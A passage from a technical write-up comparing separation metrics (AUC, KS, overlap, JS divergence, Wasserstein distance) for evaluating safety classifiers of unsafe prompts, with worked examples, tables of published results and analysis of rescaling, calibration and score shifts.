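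(0.45 + 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.33) × 0.2 = 0.386.

The plan in the table gives exactly this value, so it is the minimum. The four numbers in brackets are the gaps between the cumulative distributions, so the sum is the area between the two curves.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) gives a proof for any two distributions with finite means:

1. The distance between a safe score s and an unsafe score u is the length of the interval between them. It is therefore the total length of all values t that lie between s and u.
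2. The average distance under a plan is the chance that t lies between the paired scores, added up over all t.
3. That chance is at least |F_S(t) − F_U(t)|, because at least this share of the scores must cross t.
4. If the plan keeps the scores in order, the chance is exactly |F_S(t) − F_U(t)|.

This gives the formula

W1 = ∫ |F_S(t) − F_U(t)| dt.

S. S. Vallender published the formula in 1974. *Wasserstein distance in terms of the Comonotonicity Copula* (2023) builds on his proof and credits Giorgio Dall'Aglio with the corresponding result for higher powers. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (2021) derives the formula using copulas, functions that describe how two random variables depend on each other.

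*Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025) uses the same sum of gaps times steps for discrete data. SciPy's `wasserstein_distance` function takes two lists of raw scores and needs no bins or smoothing, whereas its `jensenshannon` function takes the share of each class at each level. Given the five safe shares and the five unsafe shares from the worked example, `wasserstein_distance` would treat them as scores and return 0.06.

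At each threshold, the gap between the curves is the difference between TPR and FPR. In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023) show that dividing W1, the area between the curves, by the length of the score range gives the average size of this difference when all thresholds in the range count equally. They use the result to compare the credit scores of two groups of people, but the mathematics is the same for safe and unsafe prompts. In the worked example, TPR exceeds FPR by 0.386 on average over thresholds from 0 to 1, and by at most 0.60, which is the KS statistic.

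### When W1 is the difference between the means

In the worked example, the mean score is 0.274 for safe prompts and 0.660 for unsafe ones. The difference is 0.386, the same as W1. The two are equal whenever the unsafe class scores at least as high as the safe class at every quantile. For example, its 10th percentile must be at least as high as the safe class's 10th percentile. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. *ODC and ROC curves, comparison curves, and stochastic dominance* (Ledwina and Zagdański, 2024) defines it as F_S(x) ≥ F_U(x) for all x. This condition holds exactly when the ROC curve never dips below the diagonal.

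The proof uses the transport plan that keeps the scores in order. Under stochastic dominance, every safe score moves up or stays where it is, so the average distance moved is the average rise, which equals the difference between the means. If some scores have to move down, their distances still add to W1 but reduce the difference between the means, so W1 is larger than that difference.

W1 doesn't show which group scores higher, so reversing all the scores would leave it unchanged. For example, suppose every safe prompt scores 0.5, while half of the unsafe prompts score 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both means are 0.5 and AUC is 0.5, but W1 is 0.40, slightly more than in the worked example. Becker and colleagues suggest splitting such a distance into the part where one group scores higher and the part where the other does. Here each part is 0.20. For a safety classifier, only the part where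 unsafe prompts score higher is desirable, so testers should report the difference between the means alongside W1.

In medicine, a common measure is the difference between the mean predicted risks of people with and without a disease, which *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* calls Yates's discrimination slope. The increase in this slope from an old model to a new one is the integrated discrimination improvement. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes it using the integrals of TPR and FPR over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. In the worked example, these integrals equal the two class means, 0.660 and 0.274. The change in W1 from one classifier to another is therefore the integrated discrimination improvement, if both classifiers have stochastic dominance and give scores from 0 to 1.

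### Units and temperature

W1 is in the same units as the scores. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change W1, but multiplying them by a positive constant multiplies W1 by that constant. If the worked example used percentages instead of probabilities, W1 would be 38.6.

Other changes of scale can change W1 by a less obvious amount. Many classifiers first compute a logit, which can be any real number, and then turn it into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose every safe prompt has a logit of −4 and every unsafe prompt has a logit of +4. The probabilities are 0.018 and 0.982, so W1 is 0.964. Dividing the logits by 4 gives −1 and +1, or probabilities of 0.269 and 0.731, and W1 drops to 0.462 while AUC stays at 1. On the logit scale, W1 drops from 8 to 2.

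Developers often use temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, to calibrate an overconfident classifier. This can improve the probabilities while lowering W1. For example, the guard model from the discussion of density estimation gives 80 of 100 safe prompts a score of 0.01 and the other 20 a score of 0.99, and does the reverse for unsafe prompts. Its W1 is 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588. But one in five of the prompts it scores 0.01 is unsafe, so the scores are far too extreme. A temperature of 3.3 changes them to about 0.20 and 0.80, which matches the observed frequencies. W1 falls to 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 because the original value partly reflected overconfidence.

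A developer could also raise W1 on purpose by rescaling the scores. Becker and colleagues warn that a company could hide a disparity between groups by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups differ little and shrinking the parts where they differ a lot. The developer of a safety classifier has an incentive to do the opposite and stretch the parts where safe and unsafe content differ most. Moving the five levels of the worked example to 0.01, 0.02, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 keeps the ranking but raises W1 from 0.386 to 0.589, because the widest step is now where the cumulative distributions are furthest apart. For scores from 0 to 1, W1 cannot exceed the KS statistic, which is 0.60 here.

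### Which scale to use

The same ranking of the same 200 prompts gives these values:

| Scale | W1 |
|---|---|
| Probability | 0.386 |
| Log-odds | 2.03 |
| Probability divided by its standard deviation | 1.73 |
| Log-odds divided by their standard deviation | 1.70 |
| Calibrated probability | 0.431 |
| Rank, as a share of all prompts | 0.369 |

On the probability scale, W1 is at most 1 and easy to read, but differences between scores near 0 or between scores near 1 barely affect it. Converting scores to log-odds spreads out these extremes, sometimes too much. If one unsafe prompt scored 0.999999 instead of 0.9, W1 would rise by 0.001 on the probability scale and by 0.116 on the log-odds scale. A score of exactly 0 or 1 would make W1 infinite on the log-odds scale.

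Dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes the effect of multiplying them by a constant, which is useful for probes because their units are arbitrary. The table calculates this standard deviation from the average of the variances within the two classes. When one class's scores stochastically dominate the other's, the resulting distance is Cohen's d, the difference between the means in standard deviations. Other order-preserving changes to the scores can still change the result, although probabilities and log-odds give nearly the same value in this example. The method fails for the classifier with logits of −4 and +4 because the standard deviation within each class is 0, and dividing by it is undefined.

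Calibrated probabilities are the best choice if the aim is to compare classifiers with different kinds of score. For the value in the table, each score is replaced by the share of unsafe prompts among those that received it. If π is the share of unsafe examples, W1 for calibrated scores is

W1 = Var(score) / (π(1 − π)).

When the scores are calibrated, W1 is the share of the variation between safe and unsafe that the score explains. Calibration gives scores the same meaning for every classifier, so overconfidence can't raise W1. Testers should fit the calibration on separate examples and use the same proportion of unsafe examples, π, for every classifier, because W1 depends on π.

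### The version based on ranks

Replacing each score with its rank removes the choice of scale, but it also removes the information that distinguishes W1 from AUC. A prompt's rank here is the share of all prompts that score lower, with ties counting half. When the classes are equal in size, this is the average of the share of safe prompts that score lower and the share of unsafe prompts that score lower. These two shares have means of AUC and ½ for unsafe prompts, and ½ and 1 − AUC for safe prompts, so the mean ranks of the two classes differ by AUC − ½. With stochastic dominance, this difference is also the W1 distance between the two classes' ranks, which is 0.3685 in the worked example.

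When neither group's score distribution stochastically dominates the other's, W1 on ranks is larger than AUC's distance from ½. Becker and colleagues prefer W1 to AUC because it doesn't let a group's disadvantage at one threshold cancel its advantage at another. But a safety classifier that scores an unsafe prompt below a safe one has made an error, and AUC rightly penalizes it.

Ramdas and colleagues use ranks for a different purpose. They want to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the values to expect by chance depend on the shape of that distribution, which the tester usually doesn't know. A single table of critical values, like the one for KS, is therefore impossible. Their solution has three steps:

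1. Choose one sample as the reference, for example the safe scores.
2. Replace each score in the other sample with the share of reference scores at or below it.
3. Measure the Wasserstein distance between these shares and a uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

If both samples come from the same continuous distribution, the shares should be spread evenly, whatever its shape. Ramdas and colleagues give the limiting distribution for the second Wasserstein distance and for the largest gap, which corresponds to KS. Their result does not cover scores with many ties. It is also meant for testing statistical significance, which is of little interest when a classifier obviously works.

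### The case for measuring the gap

Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, argue that a measure of separation should depend on the distances between scores. They study systems that look for defects in photographs of industrial products and give every pixel an anomaly score. Two detectors with an AUC of 1 can leave very different ranges of workable thresholds, as classifiers A and B do. The task may therefore not be almost solved, even though five recent systems had pixel-level AUCs between 0.986 and 0.993 on the benchmark MVTec AD.

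Their first measure is the area under the KS curve (AUKS), which is the integral of TPR − FPR over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It always equals the mean score of defective pixels minus the mean score of normal ones. It also equals W1 when defective pixels score at least as high as normal ones at every quantile. Otherwise it is smaller than W1, because it counts the gap as negative wherever normal pixels score higher. It reaches 1 only if every normal pixel scores 0 and every defective pixel scores 1.

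Bounded AUKS averages TPR − FPR over a narrower range of thresholds. In the worked example, averaging only over thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 would give (0.60 + 0.55)/2 = 0.575. Zhang and Du derive both limits from the normal pixels, because developers of these systems often have no defective examples when they set a threshold:

- The lower limit is the median normal score plus twice the median distance from that median. Zhang and Du estimate that the FPR there is usually between 11% and 16%.
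- The upper limit is the score that a normal pixel should exceed with a probability of 1%. Few normal pixels score that high, so they estimate it by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the normal scores above the 90th percentile.

They tested nine models, one of them in two sizes, on the 15 product categories of MVTec AD and the 12 of another benchmark, VisA. These are the results for three of the models:

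| Model | Dataset | AUC | AUKS | Bounded AUKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | MVTec AD | 0.985 | 0.406 | 0.833 |
| SuperSimpleNet | MVTec AD | 0.965 | 0.443 | 0.767 |
| EfficientAD-M | MVTec AD | 0.958 | 0.181 | 0.771 |
| Dinomaly | VisA | 0.989 | 0.358 | 0.872 |
| SuperSimpleNet | VisA | 0.960 | 0.402 | 0.800 |
| EfficientAD-M | VisA | 0.983 | 0.173 | 0.842 |

Bounded AUKS and AUC ranked Dinomaly first on both datasets. Unbounded AUKS ranked SuperSimpleNet first on both, although AUC ranked that detector sixth and ninth. Zhang and Du acknowledge that the unbounded ranking does not match the visible quality of the results, and attribute this to the thresholds at which TPR and FPR are both high or both low. Differences in scale could have the same effect, since a detector that gives defective pixels an average score of 0.3 can't have an AUKS above 0.3, however well it separates them from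 normal ones.

The evidence for Bounded AUKS comes mainly from individual cases. On VisA's cashew images, three models had AUCs between 0.951 and 0.954. Reverse Distillation had the lowest AUC but the highest Bounded AUKS, 0.794, and outlined the defects most cleanly. FastFlow had a Bounded AUKS of 0.701 and wrongly outlined large areas of background. However, Zhang and Du drew these outlines at the threshold with the best F1 score, and finding that threshold requires labelled defects. A better test of their argument would set each threshold from normal images alone and compare the errors.

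Part of the original argument also no longer applies to the bounded version. Its limits depend only on the scores of normal pixels, so once all defective pixels score above the upper limit, raising their scores further doesn't change the Bounded AUKS. Two perfect detectors with the same normal scores can therefore have the same Bounded AUKS even if one leaves a much wider range of workable thresholds.

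### Does a wide gap mean robustness?

A wide gap can result from rescaling. Multiplying the log-odds by 55 turns scores of 0.49 and 0.51 into about 0.10 and 0.90. W1 rises from 0.02 to 0.80, but the classifier is the same.

Rescaling the scores to widen the gap makes the system more robust only to disturbances that occur after the rescaling. If a paraphrase used to raise a safe prompt's score from 0.49 to 0.51, it now raises it from 0.10 to 0.90, and the classifier makes the same mistake as before. But the wider gap does help if an operator then rounds scores to one decimal place, which would have turned both 0.49 and 0.51 into 0.5. A wide gap also makes it easier to choose a threshold by hand.

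When a disturbance affects the model itself, the gap between safe and unsafe scores has to be compared with the score changes the disturbance causes. Suppose one classifier scores safe prompts 0.49 and unsafe prompts 0.51, and paraphrasing moves its scores by at most 0.005. No paraphrase crosses a threshold of 0.50. Another classifier scores the same prompts 0.10 and 0.90, but paraphrasing can move its scores by 0.45, so a safe prompt can reach 0.55 and be flagged. The first classifier is more robust to paraphrasing, even though its W1 is only 0.02 and the second's is 0.80. Testers can check this directly by scoring several versions of each prompt and counting how often the verdict changes.

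### Comparing confidence scores by W1

*Knowing When to Answer* (Tran, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses W1 to compare two confidence scores for systems that answer questions about music videos. The system should answer when its confidence is high and abstain when it is low, so the two classes to separate are correct and incorrect answers. The standard score is the probability the system assigns to its chosen answer. The proposed alternative, Adaptive Confidence Refinement (ACR), combines this probability with the output of a small network trained to predict whether the answer is correct. A second network sets the weight of each.

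For a question-answering model called TSPM, the results on three versions of the dataset were:

| Dataset | Confidence score | W1 | Cohen's d | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIC-AVQA | Standard | 0.157 | 0.979 | 10.40% |
| MUSIC-AVQA | ACR | 0.176 | 1.055 | 9.76% |
| MUSIC-AVQA-R | Standard | 0.159 | 0.883 | 17.95% |
| MUSIC-AVQA-R | ACR | 0.164 | 0.907 | 17.62% |
| MUSIC-AVQA-v2.0 | Standard | 0.134 | 0.816 | 14.97% |
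| MUSIC-AVQA-v2.0 | ACR | 0.156 | 0.914 | 13.84% |

The last column averages the error rate over all possible shares of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers.

On MUSIC-AVQA, the standard score gave a mean confidence of 0.838 for correct answers and 0.681 for incorrect ones, a difference of 0.157. With ACR, the means were 0.803 and 0.627, a difference of 0.176. These differences match the W1 values, so W1 adds nothing to the comparison of means here.

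Both scores run from 0 to 1, but a given value does not mean quite the same thing on each. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.63 percentage points for the standard score and 1.51 for ACR. The class means and TSPM's accuracy of 76.5% imply an average confidence of about 80% for the standard score and 76% for ACR. Some of the 12% rise in W1 could therefore come from the change of scale. Cohen's d, which accounts for the spread of the scores, rose by only 8%.

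The average error rate is better evidence for ACR because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores, and it fell on all three datasets. TSPM could also answer 35% of the MUSIC-AVQA questions with an error rate of at most 5% when it used ACR, compared with 30% when it used the standard score.

Tran and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their comparison on the grounds that it preserves the ranking of confidence scores. This is true for a safety classifier with two outcomes. With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can change which of two questions has the higher confidence, because the top answer's probability after scaling also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers.

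## Where the five metrics agree and where they disagree

If two classifiers' score distributions have the same general shape, the five metrics usually rank the classifiers in the same order. The metrics can disagree when unsafe scores lie on both sides of the safe ones, when the classifiers use different scales, or when one classifier is better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones.

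### Normal distributions with equal spread

Suppose the safe and unsafe scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the unsafe mean is d′ standard deviations above the safe one. Subtracting a random safe score from a random unsafe one gives a normal variable with a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add up. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

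AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

Stern credits this formula to a 2016 paper by Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin. The two densities cross once, halfway between the means. A threshold there has a TPR of Φ(d′/2) and an FPR of 1 − Φ(d′/2), so

KS = 1 − OVL = 2Φ(d′/2) − 1.

W1 is d′ times the standard deviation. The JS divergence has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives the values below.

| d′ | AUC | KS | OVL | JS (bits) | W1 (standard deviations) |
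|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 0.161 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.486 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.760 | 3 |

All five metrics improve as d′ rises, but their scales differ, so a value that looks mediocre on one can indicate the same separation as a value that looks good on another. At d′ = 2, for example, the same classifier has an AUC of 0.92 and a JS divergence of 0.49 bits.

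We can also calculate from each metric the d′ that would produce it. For the worked example, d′ is 1.58 from AUC, 1.62 from the JS divergence, 1.68 from KS or OVL, and 1.73 from W1 divided by the within-class standard deviation. These values are close, so the five-level classifier behaves much like one with equal-spread normal scores. Values far apart would suggest distributions of a different shape.

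AUC and OVL also agree closely for some distributions that aren't normal. Stern studied calibrated medical risk scores with several distributions and concluded that the two metrics seem to provide equivalent information. For instance, if the risks are spread evenly over some range, AUC is 7/6 − ⅔ × OVL. At an OVL of 0.80, that formula gives an AUC of 0.633, compared with 0.638 from Stern's formula for risks whose distribution is shaped like half a sine wave and 0.640 for normal scores with equal spread.

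### Three summaries of TPR − FPR

KS, AUC and W1 all summarize how far TPR exceeds FPR as the threshold moves. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, plots this difference against the threshold and shows that several common measures are averages of it with different weights. The three metrics have these readings:

- KS is the largest value of TPR − FPR, if unsafe examples tend to score higher.
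- AUC − ½ is the average value when thresholds are drawn at random from the safe scores.
- Signed W1, which is the mean unsafe score minus the mean safe score, is the average value when thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It equals W1 if the unsafe class scores at least as high at every quantile.

The reading of AUC follows from the ROC curve. The area under the curve is AUC and the area under the diagonal is ½, so

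AUC − ½ = ∫ (TPR − FPR) dFPR.

As the threshold falls past a score, FPR rises by the share of safe examples with that score, so the integral weights each threshold by that share.

In the worked example, a threshold drawn from the scores always equals one of the score levels. To count ties as half, we average two values of TPR − FPR, one with that level flagged and one with it not flagged.

| Threshold | Average TPR − FPR | Share of safe scores | Share of unsafe scores |
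|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.440 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.165 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Weighting the second column by either the safe shares or the unsafe shares gives 0.3685, which is AUC − ½, although the two sets of weights are very different. Baranovski proves that any mixture of the two classes gives the same result. *On the equivalence between Kolmogorov-Smirnov and ROC curve metrics for binary classification* (Adeodato and Melo, 2016) proves a version of this for lenders, who traditionally report only the largest gap. It shows that the area under the whole KS curve is AUC − ½, so lenders could report that area instead.

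These summaries can be converted directly into error rates, because the balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the FPR) is ½ × (1 − (TPR − FPR)). In the worked example, the balanced error is 0.20 at the best threshold. It averages 0.307 over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.316 over thresholds drawn from the scores. The ranking of two classifiers can therefore depend on how their operators set thresholds.

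Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, give an example in which the ranking reverses. Model A has an AUC of 0.79 and model B has one of 0.67. But model B has the better Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the true label (0 or 1), at 0.24 against 0.33. They average the loss over all relative costs of the two errors:

| How the operator sets the threshold | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
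|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| From the costs, reading scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| From the costs, by choosing what share to flag | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A ranks the examples better, but its scores are inaccurate as probabilities. Its loss is the lowest in the table if the operator uses only the ranking, but the highest if the operator leaves the threshold at 0.5.

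The JS divergence and OVL ignore the order of the scores, so they don't belong to this group. The JS divergence and the total variation distance, 1 − OVL, are f-divergences, which average a fixed convex function of the likelihood ratio between the classes. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) shows that AUC is not an f-divergence, even for the best possible ROC curve. No general formula can convert a JS divergence or an OVL into an AUC.

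### What each metric ignores

The next table applies several changes to the worked example. Values in bold differ from the original ones.

| Change | AUC | KS | OVL | JS (bits) | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8685 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.358 | 0.386 |
| Add 0.05 to every score | 0.8685 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.358 | 0.386 |
| Multiply every score by 100 | 0.8685 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.358 | **38.6** |
| Square every score | 0.8685 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.358 | **0.370** |
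| Exchange the scores 0.3 and 0.7 | **0.7375** | **0.45** | 0.40 | 0.358 | **0.238** |
| Swap the labels "safe" and "unsafe" | **0.1315** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.358 | 0.386 |

Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the five metrics, even though it can make a fixed threshold useless. Rescaling the scores, or applying another order-preserving change such as squaring, changes only W1. Swapping two score levels changes the ranking, which affects AUC, KS and W1 but not OVL or the JS divergence.

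Swapped labels are an easy mistake to make, because some datasets use 1 for "safe" and others use it for "unsafe", and some scores measure how safe a text is rather than how unsafe. Only AUC reveals the mistake. On the other four metrics, a classifier that blocks safe prompts and allows unsafe ones would look as good as the original.

Youden's index would also reveal the mistake. It would fall to 0, because *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data* (Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues, 2025) defines it using only the part of the ROC curve above the diagonal. Signed W1 would become −0.386.

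### Unsafe scores on both sides of the safe ones

In one of the examples for W1, every safe prompt scores 0.5, while half of the unsafe prompts score 0.1 and the other half 0.9. This could happen if a classifier recognized openly harmful requests but gave coded ones even lower scores than ordinary prompts. The metrics then range from no separation to perfect separation:

| AUC | KS | OVL | JS (bits) | W1 |
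|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

AUC is 0.5 because the half of the unsafe prompts at 0.9 score above every safe prompt and the half at 0.1 score below every safe prompt. KS is 0.5 because the best threshold flags the half at 0.9 and no safe prompts. OVL and the JS divergence indicate perfect separation because no safe prompt shares a score with an unsafe one, so a rule that flagged every score other than 0.5 would make no errors.

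The same conflict occurs in a milder form with overlapping distributions. For normal scores with unequal spreads, Sameni gives AUC as Φ of the difference between the means divided by √(σ_S² + σ_U²), where σ_S and σ_U are the standard deviations of the two classes. If the means are equal, AUC is 0.5 whatever the spreads. But if the standard deviations are 1 for safe prompts and 3 for unsafe ones, unsafe prompts dominate at both ends of the scale, with a KS of 0.24 and an OVL of 0.52.

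AUC and KS suit an operator who uses a single threshold, while OVL and the JS divergence matter more to a developer who can change the decision rule. In the first example, the developer could raise AUC from 0.5 to 1 by replacing each score with its distance from 0.5. Baddeley and colleagues, who work with maps that predict where species or mineral deposits occur, suggest using the shape of the ROC curve to detect such cases. They advise that thresholding is roughly appropriate if the curve is concave or convex throughout, and inappropriate otherwise. The curve in the first example is neither, because it rises to a TPR of 0.5, runs flat across the whole diagram and then rises again.

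### No overlap but a tiny gap

Classifier B, from the discussion of the JS divergence, scores all safe prompts 0.49 and all unsafe prompts 0.51. It is perfect by every metric except W1, which is only 0.02. The five-level classifier from the worked example has a much higher W1, 0.386, even though it misclassifies at least 20% of its test prompts.

Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, explain why the Wasserstein distance (W1) is a poor guide to the number of errors. They consider two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means 2 apart. W1 is 2 for any standard deviation, but the errors depend entirely on the standard deviation. AUC falls from 0.998 to 0.556 when the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 10.

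By contrast, a one-to-one transformation of the scores doesn't change which combinations of false positives and misses are possible, even if it changes W1.

On a bounded scale, W1 provides some information about errors because, as Mullhaupt and Peng note, it sets a minimum for the total variation distance. For scores from 0 to 1, that minimum is W1 itself. A W1 of 0.386 therefore guarantees that OVL is at most 0.614, while a W1 of 0.02 guarantees only that OVL is at most 0.98.

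If an operator can set the threshold at 0.50 and the scores stay as they were in testing, the operator should prefer the classifier with the tiny gap. W1 matters if something later shifts or rounds the scores.

### A few certain detections or a better overall ranking

AUC and KS can disagree even when both classifiers have sensible, concave ROC curves. Suppose classifier C gives 60% of unsafe prompts a top score that no safe prompt receives, but cannot tell the other 40% from safe prompts. Its ROC curve rises vertically to a TPR of 0.60 and then runs straight to the top right corner. Its AUC is 0.60 + 0.40 × ½ = 0.80, since an unsafe prompt from the second group outscores a safe one half the time. Classifier D's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for safe and unsafe prompts, and its d′ is 1.47.

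| Measure | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| KS | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| OVL | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| JS (bits) | 0.396 | 0.308 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.604 | 0.195 |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 0.640 | 0.573 |
| TPR at 25% FPR | 0.700 | 0.786 |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 0.875 | 0.571 |

D does better on AUC, while C does better on KS, OVL and the JS divergence. Either could do better on W1, depending on how far C's top score is from its other scores.

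The ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 14.5%. If a public chatbot automatically refuses flagged prompts, its operator can rarely accept refusing more than a small share of safe ones, and so should choose C, which catches three times as many unsafe prompts as D at an FPR of 1%. D is better as the first stage of a system that passes every flagged prompt to a slower, more accurate classifier. Such a system can tolerate many false alarms at the first stage, but an unsafe prompt missed there never reaches the second.

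If people review the flagged prompts, the limit is often on the total number of flags. Sameni describes this constraint for hospitals that can admit only so many patients. If π is the share of unsafe prompts and m is the share of traffic that the reviewers can read, the threshold has to satisfy

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR ≤ m.

Suppose one prompt in a hundred is unsafe. If the reviewers can read 2% of the traffic, C catches 61% of the unsafe prompts and D catches 26%. If they can read 30%, C catches 72% and D catches 82%.

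Sometimes neither AUC nor KS identifies the better classifier when only a fixed number of cases can be selected. In Baranovski's example, a lender ranks ten applicants, five of whom would repay, but has money for only three loans. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B has one of 0.72, and the example's values give both a KS of 0.60. Yet one of model A's top three applicants would default, while all of model B's top three would repay. Model A's higher AUC comes from its ranking further down the list, where the lender makes no loans. Baranovski recommends comparing TPR − FPR under the policy the lender will use, which gives 0.2 for model A and 0.6 for model B.

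These conflicts can occur only if the ROC curves cross. If one classifier's curve is above the other's at every FPR, that classifier has the higher AUC and KS. If the curves are also concave, it has the lower OVL and the higher JS divergence too, because adding suitable random noise to its scores would reproduce the other classifier's curve. W1 can still be higher for the other classifier if the two classifiers' scores are on different scales.

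### The range of AUC for a given KS

For a concave ROC curve, KS limits how high or low AUC can be. If J is the value of KS, then

(1 + J)/2 ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)²/2.

The proof compares the ROC curve with straight lines:

1. At the best threshold, the curve passes through a point that is J above the diagonal.
2. A concave curve never dips below the straight lines that join this point to the two ends of the curve. These lines form a triangle with the diagonal, and the area of the triangle is J/2 wherever along the curve the point lies. Adding the ½ below the diagonal gives the lower limit, (1 + J)/2.
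3. No point of the curve is more than J above the diagonal, so TPR is at most FPR + J. It also cannot exceed 1.
4. The highest possible curve therefore starts at a TPR of J, rises parallel to the diagonal until TPR reaches 1, and stays there. The part of the square above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − J, which has an area of (1 − J)²/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives the upper limit.

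| KS | Lowest AUC | AUC for equal-spread normal scores | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.640 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.771 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.883 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.965 | 0.98 |

This range of AUC values is J(1 − J)/2 wide, where J is the KS statistic, so its width is at most 0.125. That is still enough for KS and AUC to rank many pairs of classifiers differently. A classifier with a KS of 0.60 can have an AUC as high as 0.92, and a second classifier is guaranteed to exceed that AUC only if its KS is above 0.84.

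Several of the classifiers discussed so far have a KS of exactly 0.60:

| Classifier | AUC | JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, each wrong 20% of the time | 0.800 | 0.278 |
| Classifier C | 0.800 | 0.396 |
| Worked example | 0.869 | 0.358 |
| Three levels, with all errors at the middle one | 0.920 | 0.600 |

The first and last classifiers are at opposite ends of the range for both AUC and the JS divergence. Between those extremes, the two metrics can rank classifiers differently. AUC is higher for the worked example than for C, but the JS divergence is higher for C.

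The upper limit on AUC holds even if the ROC curve isn't concave. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) discusses a version that replaces KS with the total variation distance between human and machine-written text. If that distance is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595 on single texts. Earlier researchers had concluded from this limit that detection becomes impossible as language models improve. Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a detector can often examine many texts from the same account. If the texts are independent, the distance between the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows, which raises the limit on AUC.

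The lower limit holds only if the ROC curve is concave. For a curve of any shape that passes through a known point, Sameni bounds AUC between TPR × (1 − FPR) and 1 − (1 − TPR) × FPR. At the best threshold of the worked example, where TPR is 0.85 and FPR is 0.25, these bounds are 0.64 and 0.96. The classifier with unsafe scores on both sides of the safe ones has a TPR of 0.5 at an FPR of 0, so the lower bound on its AUC is 0.5, which is also its actual AUC. A concave curve with the same KS would have an AUC of at least 0.75. An AUC well below (1 + KS)/2 on a large test set therefore suggests that the scores don't suit a single threshold.

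## Shifted scores: when separation stays high and the threshold fails

All five metrics compare safe scores with unsafe scores, but a threshold is a fixed number. If the scores of both classes shift by the same amount, the metrics stay the same but the threshold is then in the wrong place. This can happen when a developer updates the underlying model, rewords the classification prompt or applies the classifier to a new kind of text. A new threshold fixes this only if unsafe examples still score higher than safe ones.

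### Three shifts in the worked example

The table shows two shifts of the five-level classifier and a third case in which two languages have different score levels. The threshold is 0.5 throughout.

| Case | AUC | KS | OVL | JS (bits) | W1 | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.869 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.358 | 0.386 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| All scores fall by 0.1 | 0.869 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.358 | 0.386 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
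| Only safe scores rise, by one level | 0.730 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Two languages with an offset | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When all scores fall by 0.1, prompts that used to score 0.5 drop below the threshold. The classifier then misses 35 of the 100 unsafe prompts instead of 15, but none of the five metrics changes. Accuracy can improve. If there are also 900 safe prompts, false alarms fall from 225 to 90, and the overall error rate drops from 24% to 12.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 restores the original TPR and FPR exactly.

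The size of a shift does not reliably predict its effect on decisions. A fall of 0.01 would have changed the same decisions as the fall of 0.1, and a rise of 0.1 would have changed none. A drift monitor that compares the new scores with the old ones could detect the change without labels, since W1 between the two sets is 0.10.

Safe scores might rise while unsafe scores stay the same if many harmless prompts began to mention a violent news event. In the example, safe prompts at the top level stay there and all the others move up one level. FPR doubles to 0.50, while TPR stays at 0.85. All five metrics get worse because the classes have moved closer together. Raising the threshold to 0.7 brings FPR back to 0.25 but lowers TPR to 0.65, so no threshold restores both original rates.

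### Groups with different score levels

In the last row of the table, a classifier scores 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts in each of two languages, X and Y. In X, every safe prompt scores 0.1 and every unsafe prompt scores 0.3. In Y, the scores are 0.5 and 0.7. The classifier separates the classes perfectly within each language, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags every prompt in Y and none in X, so its decisions depend entirely on the language.

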